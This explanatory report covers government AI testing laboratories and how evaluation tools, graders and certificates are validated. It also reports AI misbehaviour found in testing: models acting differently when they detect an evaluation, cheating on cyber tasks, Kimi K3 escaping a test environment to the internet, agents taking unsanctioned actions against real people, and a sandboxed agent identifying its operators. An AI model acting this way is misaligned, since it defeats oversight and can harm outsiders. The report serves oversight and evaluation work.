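# Government AI testing laboratories and the validation of evaluation tools: what they can certify and what they cannot

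## What a test, a validation and a certificate each claim

Several governments now run laboratories that test advanced AI models and publish the results, along with guidance on how to test. The United States has a centre at its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, and both belong to an international network with ten members. Ministries, companies and regulators read the results to answer a broader question, usually whether a product is safe to use. Getting from a test result to that answer involves several separate claims, each with its own name.

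An *evaluation* is a planned test of an AI model or system that yields a measurement or a finding. The *evaluation tool* is whatever produces the result, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks, known as items), a grader (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer passes), the software that runs the test, or a method for finding hidden faults in a model. *Validation* means showing with evidence that an evaluation tool measures what people use it to measure. *Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined product, process or person meets stated requirements. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work.

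NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future testing standard uses "validation" differently, to mean checking an AI system against the needs of the organisation that will use it. With *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public in August 2026 how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Below, "validation" on its own means validation of the tool.

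Suppose a government office that pays housing benefit wants an AI assistant to help its staff answer letters. The assistant can search claimants' files. The office wants to know whether it will refuse to disclose personal records to people who have no right to them. A laboratory sends the underlying model 500 requests for records, and the model refuses all 500. If the office now concludes that it can safely buy the product, it is relying on five claims:

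1. The model passed these 500 items.
2. The items measure refusal to disclose personal records.
3. The laboratory ran them competently.
4. The behaviour will hold in the office.
5. The product meets a stated requirement.

None of these claims follows from the ones above it. An excellent laboratory could run a test with useless items, and even a test with good items could be nothing like the work in the office. Each claim needs its own evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what the laboratory tested and what it was trying to find out.

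### Model and system

A model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model plus everything built around it: standing instructions, connections to files, access controls, filters, and the staff who check its work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal idea of general-purpose AI to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which defines both general-purpose models and general-purpose systems. It argues that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. That is a good reason for a government laboratory to test models.

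The laboratory's result helps the housing office less, because a model's refusals don't carry over as dependably to a system built on it. The laboratory tested the model alone, but the office will buy a product whose vendor has instructed the model to be as helpful as possible to caseworkers and has given it a search tool. Those additions could make disclosure more likely. The product could also make disclosure less likely, since access controls can protect the files even when the model wouldn't refuse a request. The model's result could therefore lead the office to overestimate or underestimate the product's risk.

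In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to attach each finding to a defined service, with its version, components, users, data and controls on record, rather than to a developer, model family or brand. An updated model would need a new review. One obstacle, which NIST describes in its outline, is that developers know the model but rarely see how customers use it, while customers know their own setting but lack the developer's technical insight.

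### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can pick one person's address out of ten thousand files or identify an unnamed claimant from an age, a street and an illness. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do, such as how often it hands over a record in response to ordinary requests. A safeguard test measures how well the protections hold against someone trying to get past them, such as a caller who poses as a doctor in an emergency or asks for the address one line at a time.

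These aims call for different test designs. Capability testing depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its *Best Practice* for automated evaluations that an evaluator looking for the upper bound of a capability may need to adjust the prompts to reduce refusals. In a propensity test of disclosure, the refusals are the result, so adjusting the prompts to eliminate them would remove what the test is meant to measure. A score from one kind of test also cannot replace a score from the other, because a model that cannot find the record cannot leak it, while one that can find it may or may not disclose it.

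The office's question is about propensity and safeguards, which two of the main government guides mostly leave out. The International Network's guide mainly covers capability evaluations and excludes propensity evaluations and safeguard testing, including refusal testing. NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing also "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", as quoted in Princeton University's comments on the draft, although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour.

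### From a score to a concept

Even the claim that the model passed 500 items needs some evidence. It applies only to one version of the model, run with particular settings and judged by a particular grader. The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the provider that served it and the settings. Evaluators also need to check the grader, because a rule that searches for the words "I can't share that" would pass a reply that opens with those words and then gives the address. If the grader is a language model, the Network wants evaluators to compare its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. These checks give the office solid evidence about how the model handled those 500 requests.

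Those requests may still not measure *refusal to disclose personal records*. Such refusal is what psychologists call a construct, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines as an unobservable attribute that a test is intended to measure. An evaluator sees only answers to particular requests and infers the attribute from them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept that people say it measures.

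A multiple-choice safety quiz can show that a model knows a rule without showing that it would follow the rule. Suppose the 500 items are like this one: a claimant's sister telephones and asks for the claimant's new address; should the assistant (a) give it, (b) give only the street, or (c) decline unless the claimant has consented? A model that picks (c) knows the rule, but it had no address to disclose, no user pressing for an answer and no half-finished letter that needed the address. People can pass written exams on data protection and still disclose personal information over the telephone. A model could in principle do the same, and its quiz score would not distinguish it from a model that keeps the address private.

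*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two threats to construct validity, and the quiz has both. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test covers only part of the concept. The quiz tests knowledge but not conduct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the concept affects the score. A model that has learned to choose the most cautious-sounding option will do well on the quiz whatever it knows about privacy.

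Replacing the quiz with open requests would help, but not completely. If all 500 requests come from people with no right to the record, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even though it would also refuse a claimant who asks for her own file. Whether that is a failure depends on what the office meant by refusal, which is why the International Network asks evaluators for a precise definition before they test anything. It also asks them to explain why they chose their tasks, state what the test leaves out, and compare it with existing tests of similar things. Another useful check is to run the test on a positive control, a model known to leak records, which the test should catch.

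Even a very large set of tests can leave some abilities untested. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A laboratory could run all of those questions carefully and still learn nothing directly about these abilities.

### Competence and validity as separate questions

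To judge whether the laboratory ran the items competently, an assessor has to examine its people, equipment and records. Testing laboratories of all kinds, from water analysis to toy safety, use ISO/IEC 17025 to show their competence. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish this standard under the title *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017).

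The standard defines verification as the provision of objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. It defines validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may also be validated for human serum. Serum contains proteins and other substances that can disturb a reading, so a chemist could follow every step correctly and still report a wrong number. Handling water samples well therefore does not show that the procedure works on serum.

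ISO/IEC 17025 treats verification and validation separately. Before a laboratory introduces a method, it must verify that it can perform the method properly, and it must keep the records. Validation establishes whether the method suits its purpose. Eurachem's *The importance of being fit for purpose*, a leaflet for analytical chemists, explains that in practice laboratories verify their own use of published standard methods and carry out comprehensive validation studies for new in-house ones. Validation costs much more than verification, so a laboratory saves money when somebody else has already done it. According to *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*, from the international wine organisation (OIV), a laboratory that adopts a collaboratively studied method already found fit for its purpose needs only to show that it can achieve the stated performance.

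For a laboratory that has to do that part itself, IAEA's *Method validation*, a text from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists the techniques:

- calibration against reference materials
- comparison with other validated methods
- comparison between laboratories
- systematic study of the factors that influence results
- assessment of the uncertainty in the results

An AI laboratory can attempt most of these, and a positive control is roughly its version of a reference material. But it usually lacks a method that others have already validated for the question at hand. When NIST released its draft guide for comment, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A laboratory that faithfully runs a public benchmark is like the wine chemist with the ready-made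 method, except that the benchmark may never have been validated. Kalkar and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 17025 on this point and want evaluators to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers more than procedure. A joint communiqué from ISO and two international accreditation bodies, ILAC and IAF, describes a laboratory that fulfils the standard as meeting the requirements necessary to deliver "technically valid test results" consistently. The laboratory must validate the methods it develops itself, but each validation is for a particular use, and the laboratory may claim conformity only for the range of activities it has defined. If the housing office asked for the multiple-choice quiz and the laboratory thought the quiz inappropriate, the standard would require the laboratory to tell the office.

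### From the laboratory to the office

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. It is easy to confuse with construct validity, so suppose the test has no construct validity problem. The 500 items are now realistic requests from strangers, mixed with legitimate ones, and the model tells them apart perfectly. In the office, a caseworker with every right to see the files asks the assistant to draft a reply to a landlord and to "include the relevant background". The assistant searches the files and mentions the tenant's psychiatric treatment. Nobody asked for a record, so the assistant had no improper request to refuse. The test measured refusal of improper requests quite well, but in this office the assistant leaks private information while carrying out a legitimate request.

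Test conditions can also change a model's behaviour. The International Network warns that a model may act differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation. NIST cautions in its outline that a component or system that seems to work well in one evaluation may not perform similarly in deployment, where people and organisations interact with it differently.

The evidence for this claim has to come from the housing office, or from a setting built to resemble it, with the same product, the same kinds of letter and caseworkers doing their ordinary work, and from monitoring after launch. This is close to what NIST means by validating an AI system, which it says requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's requirements. A government laboratory that tests a model before release has none of that information about the housing office.

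### From a result to a certificate

A test report, even an accurate one, is not a certificate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that testing provides information about whether a product fulfils requirements but does not include an attestation, a formal statement that fulfilment has been demonstrated. That statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer issues it, and a certification if an organisation independent of both manufacturer and user does. Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation*, which uses the definition from the 2020 edition of the international vocabulary, notes that the assurance an attestation gives is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee.

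An accreditor assesses the laboratory that tests the assistant or the body that certifies it, never the assistant itself. When a vendor advertises that "an accredited laboratory tested our product," the word "accredited" describes the laboratory, not the product.

A certifier first needs a requirement that someone can check. "In the configuration sold to this office, the assistant discloses a record in fewer than one in a thousand unauthorised requests of the following types" might qualify, whereas "The assistant protects privacy" is too vague. The laboratory and its customer then need a decision rule, the ISO/IEC 17025 term for a rule on how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating that a product conforms. The rule matters here because even 500 refusals out of 500 requests are too few to establish a disclosure rate below one in a thousand with the usual 95 percent confidence.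 Certifiers may also need surveillance, which is repeated checking to keep a statement valid while the product changes. Surveillance would be most of the work for an assistant whose vendor replaces the model every few months.

A certificate's value depends on how the requirement is worded. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is confidence in its electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is inadequate. A certificate under that standard could still be true. Likewise, if the requirement for the assistant were "refuses every item in this 500-item set", an independent body could honestly certify the product after it refused all 500, even if the items were the multiple-choice quiz and the assistant later leaked records in the office.

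## Which government laboratories test AI, and what force their findings have

The American and British government laboratories that test AI models cannot keep a model off the market, even if the results are bad. They test models that developers choose to hand over, and no law obliges a developer to act on the findings. Governments do sometimes delay a release, but through other officials and by other means. The European Union has gone further by giving its regulator the power to demand access to a model and fine the developer.

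### The American centre and the rest of NIST

The American laboratory has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came after 13 August 2026, when the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) still wrote "CAISI" in a letter to Lutnick, and by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name. It probably happened around 30 September, when NIST last revised its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the centre still tests commercial models.

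According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and looks for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted) in those from adversary countries. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual duty for a laboratory.

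Under that mandate, CAISI has no reason to test whether the housing office's assistant keeps claimants' records private. The closest it comes is an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys models for USAi, a federal AI service.

The wider NIST laboratory does work that is closer to the housing office's question. A March 2026 presentation to NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026) listed the centre alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, which works on how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems. That laboratory evaluates generated text, images, video and code, and a programme called ARIA helps organisations evaluate their own systems. Both parts of NIST also write guidance on testing. The housing office could borrow a method from the Information Technology Laboratory but would still have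 to do the testing itself or pay someone to do it.

CAISI is small for what the government asks of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from July 2026, puts its funding for the year at about $15 million and reports that its British counterpart has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The report's source, a White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might get the centre's findings heard sooner, but it could also make unwelcome findings harder to publish.

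### How the American centre gets its models

On 5 May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before their public release and to continue testing them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased.

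Developers often give testers versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes it easier to elicit what the model can do, but it limits what a buyer can conclude from a high score, because the public version might refuse most of the same requests. A low score is more reassuring, since the testers faced fewer refusals, although they may still have failed to elicit the model's best work.

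According to NIST's March presentation, the centre's memoranda of understanding with developers give testers privileged access before and after release, and the testers share their results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the model (get round its safeguards) without breaking the contract. Separate research agreements with outside groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give the centre private benchmarks, which developers are less likely to have trained on.

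The May agreements also support testing in classified environments, where specialists can work with material that they couldn't show a company. Much of the expertise needed for this lies outside NIST, so the centre chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. In March, its members came from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government may join a test, and the taskforce passes findings on to national security agencies.

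The public learned about these arrangements from an announcement that soon disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The Commerce Department gave no explanation.

### The British institute and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and for whether they act against their users' intentions. It also tests developers' safeguards by attacking them. Like CAISI, it depends on voluntary access, but it publishes much more about American models. In 2026, it released evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also gives away much of its testing software.

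According to Transformer's commentary, UK AISI has more influence inside government than CAISI, although it too lacks direct regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The commentary also notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about which laboratory is better at testing, because CAISI shares its results in confidence and some of them may be secret.

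Both belong to the international network, together with the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network compares methods and runs joint exercises, but it has no power over developers. One exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, whose acronym is also CAISI, tests jointly with its counterparts and gives guidance to developers, users and the public.

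### Reading the assessment of Kimi K3

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, summarising The Wall Street Journal, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials and expected internal testing to continue. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

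The silence was brief, or at least partial, as NIST has since published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Khanna also wrote in his letter that the centre had reportedly stopped covering propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration's own action plan had asked for research on that topic.

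In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI wrote a joint report on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. The two laboratories measured its cyber capabilities and found that it trails the leading American closed-weight models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. Khanna quotes their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or ...".

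The first finding ranks Kimi K3 behind the strongest American models but does not establish whether it could do serious damage. The ranking could stay the same even if every model became more dangerous. In a separate study, UK AISI found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If Kimi K3 lagged by a similar amount, it would roughly match the best closed models of the previous winter.

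The second finding, on safeguards, suggests that a model can trail American models and still be less safe. But the sentence describes attempted cyberattacks, which may not have succeeded, and it gives no harm rate, the share of trials in which a model produces the harmful result. Even a good result would have offered limited protection, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

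The laboratories called their assessment preliminary. Two of UK AISI's other findings are further reasons to be careful with any score of this kind, though neither shows that the ranking of Kimi K3 is wrong. Raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a ranking depends partly on the limit the testers chose. UK AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can pass a task without having the skill the task was meant to measure.

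A cyber assessment doesn't answer most safety questions, including whether the model would give a benefits claimant false advice or disclose someone's medical history. It also can't replace a test of how a model behaves when pursuing another goal. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped another tester's environment in August and reached the open internet.

### The unpublished American framework

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a second US government route for testing, which CAISI does not lead. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early access. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The director of the NSA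 decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it ahead of a wider release.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. An official confirmed this to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order makes the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models secret but does not classify the framework itself. The White House chose to keep the framework private, and the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going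 to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents became public anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models such as Kimi K3. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

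Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that discussed the framework with officials. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that researchers, policymakers and American allies were among those who had to guess at its contents. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, critics were still asking for public criteria for trusted partners.

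Keeping the test items secret is defensible, because developers could train a model on published items and attackers could learn from them which skills the government worries about. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who takes part, what the government may do with a model, and how it reports a result.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time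 and money, but it would separate the assessor from the decision-maker without making the benchmark public.

### Who can compel access, delay a release or fine a developer

Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models. Even so, the US government interfered with two releases in the same month, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with either.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Transformer's commentary describes CAISI as peripheral to the decision, although it seems to have tested the model only days earlier. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump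 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology reaches the wrong people. The department's export-control bureau did that evaluation, and customers could not take the withdrawal as a finding that the models were safe.

In the second case, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. The restrictions ended in July, but a White House official denied to Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, that the government had cleared the model: "No such permission is required or granted." By the government's account, then, OpenAI had complied with a request it was free to refuse.

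Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce their duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model.

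| Body | How it gets access to a model | Power to delay or restrict a release | Power to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreement | None | None |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreement | None | None |
| NSA-led review under Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None | None |
| US Commerce Department | Needs none to impose export controls | Can restrict who receives the model | Only for breaches of export law |
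| European Commission, through the AI Office | Can demand it | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from political theory, under which an overseer must be able to see what the overseen party does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. The US regulator of medical devices meets all three conditions, since it publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory committee meetings and can order recalls. CAISSI and UK AISI meet the first when developers cooperate, and they can discuss their findings with a company. They can't impose consequences, except perhaps by publishing findings that embarrass a developer, and only UK AISI has recently published much about American models. The AI Office has all three powers on paper.

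### An incident in the British laboratory

UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute identified no real-world harm.

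Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but that figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. UK AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse, which are normally on for customers.

UK AISI then changed the security of its test environment. On 1 October it published an account of the changes and the remaining work, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. CAISSI has since issued practices for incident readiness during training and evaluation. Developers also needed the advice, because in the same summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests, in Meta's case after a set-up mistake at a security firm.

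UK AISI already had some warning that its test environments revealed too much. In an experiment it described in April, it put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and took precautions to hide the agent's location. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

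Laboratories that test AI have to trade safety against realism. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders but may lead testers to underestimate what a model could do with it, while leaving the connection open means a containment failure can reach people who never agreed to take part. Chemists who test water don't face this trade-off, because a water sample can't act on its own. A competent AI laboratory has to limit what its agents can reach, watch them while they run, and be able to stop them quickly.

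### Voluntary testing or a statutory duty

The incident intensified a British argument over whether testing before release should remain voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament on 8 July that UK AISI already received early access to recent leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. By early August the government had not committed to a compulsory scheme.

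The best evidence for voluntary testing is the work that cooperative developers have let the laboratories do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI first judged them useless to an attacker, then found a way to combine them with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI spent months attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI repaired flaws and strengthened its monitoring in response.

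A regulator with a legal right of access might have received the model and a stack of documents, then waited weeks for each answer. Engineers who talk to the testers every week can help them more, and engineers have less reason to be candid if an admission might lead to a fine.

That account comes from the company under test, and the repairs it describes were quick and in the company's interest. A developer would find it harder to act on a finding that delayed its release by months while its competitors carried on, and the voluntary arrangements don't oblige it to wait or even to keep giving access. A company that refuses testing can also reach the market sooner than one that agrees to it. A statutory duty would put all developers under the same rule. It could also protect the laboratory, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model have a reason to be lenient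 with the current one.

The case for a duty to provide access seems to me to need little more than that.

A duty to pass a test before release is harder to defend, because Parliament would first have to decide whether the test covers the model alone or an agent with its tools, credentials and internet access. It would also need a test that measures the danger it has in mind. If the law named a poor test, developers would plan their releases around passing it, and replacing it could take another act of Parliament.

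## How a benchmark and its grader are validated

Two recent documents give voluntary guidance on how to validate a benchmark for language models. NIST released the first, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft, because NIST's list of the centre's publications showed no final version in early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished the second, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who want to use a benchmark built by someone else.

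The housing office's 500 requests for records measure a propensity, which puts them outside the Network's scope, but the same steps apply to them.

### Choosing the items

The laboratory starts with the purpose of the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a practical method for defining it from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation. The evaluator names the decision the work will inform, then works out which results would change it. If the office would buy the assistant at any score above 90 percent, it shouldn't pay for a month of testing to separate 97 percent from 98.

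Next, the laboratory defines what it wants to measure. Its definition of "disclosing a record" must be precise enough that two people who read the same reply would usually agree on whether it counts. The definition should settle, for example, whether it counts to give a street name without a house number, or to confirm that somebody receives benefit. If the concept has several components, the Network wants evaluators to measure them separately. To turn away a caller who poses as a doctor, a model has to recognise both that the caller has no right to the file and that an address is personal information. A model that fails could lack either ability, and a single score would not show which.

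The laboratory then has to justify the items. If the benchmark measures the construct directly, the laboratory mainly has to show that the items cover the relevant tasks and resemble real use. The multiple-choice privacy quiz is only related to the construct, so the laboratory would need threat models and subject experts to support the connection. Some benchmarks are meant to predict a later outcome, such as complaints after launch. These would be the most useful to the office but the hardest to justify, because someone has to track the products after launch and compare the complaints with the earlier scores.

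The laboratory should also read the items, since the answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some agents solved a task and expressed confidence in their answer but were marked wrong, which made them look overconfident. When the researchers used only items they had checked, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

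Reading the items also shows when they lack variety. If all 500 requests are "Please send me the file of" plus a name, the laboratory has more or less asked one question 500 times, and any quirk in the wording affects the whole score.

Finally, the laboratory checks the benchmark's difficulty. Evaluators call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If four candidate models each refuse at least 498 of the 500 requests, the office can't use the test to choose among them. Saturation is less of a problem if the office only wants to know whether a model clears a minimum, although the items might still be too easy. If caseworkers wrongly disclose a record in 3 percent of the same requests, the office can compare the model with that human baseline.

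### Fixing the protocol

The protocol covers every operating decision, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring rule. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve the plan before testing the model. It also insists on the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to elicit each model's best performance, provided the laboratory tunes them on items left out of the final score.

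A model can refuse a request one time and comply with it the next. Setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't entirely prevent this, partly because of how providers batch requests on their servers. The laboratory therefore runs each item several times and has to decide how to combine the results.

That decision can change the result substantially. Suppose the model discloses a record in 10 percent of its attempts at one request. The average failure rate on that item is 10 percent. If the laboratory instead fails the item whenever any of ten attempts goes wrong, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, assuming that the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a caller who asks once and the second to a caller who asks ten times.

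Test results also depend on who serves the model. Two providers can get materially different performance from the same open model, for example because one has compressed the weights to save money. The Network suggests doing small trial runs and comparing them with published scores, to catch a badly served model before the full test.

### What an imperfect grader does to the result

Grading thousands of replies by hand is tedious, so laboratories often use another language model to do it. The Network treats this as a decision that needs justifying, because automation tends to steer evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains a postcode, but it is much harder to check whether an age, a street and an illness together identify a claimant.

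A grader can make two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of real failures that it passes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good replies that it fails. The failure rate that the laboratory reports depends on both:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests and discloses a record in 40 of them, a true failure rate of 4 percent. The grader has a miss rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so it catches 30 of the 40 failures and wrongly fails 48 of the 960 good replies. The laboratory reports 78 failures, or 7.8 percent, which is almost double the true rate, and most of those 78 replies are fine. Yet the grader was right about 942 of the 1,000 replies, so a laboratory that reported only "94 percent agreement with human judgement" would make it sound excellent.

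With the same grader, other models would produce these results per 1,000 replies:

| True failure rate | Real failures caught | Good replies wrongly failed | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 4% | 30 | 48 | 7.8% |
| 30% | 225 | 35 | 26.0% |
| 60% | 450 | 20 | 47.0% |

The grader overstates the failure rate of models that fail less than about 17 percent of the time and understates it for models that fail more often. At about 17 percent, false alarms and misses cancel out. Failures are rare in most safety tests, so false alarms distort the total more than misses do, but misses hide the failures that the laboratory was looking for.

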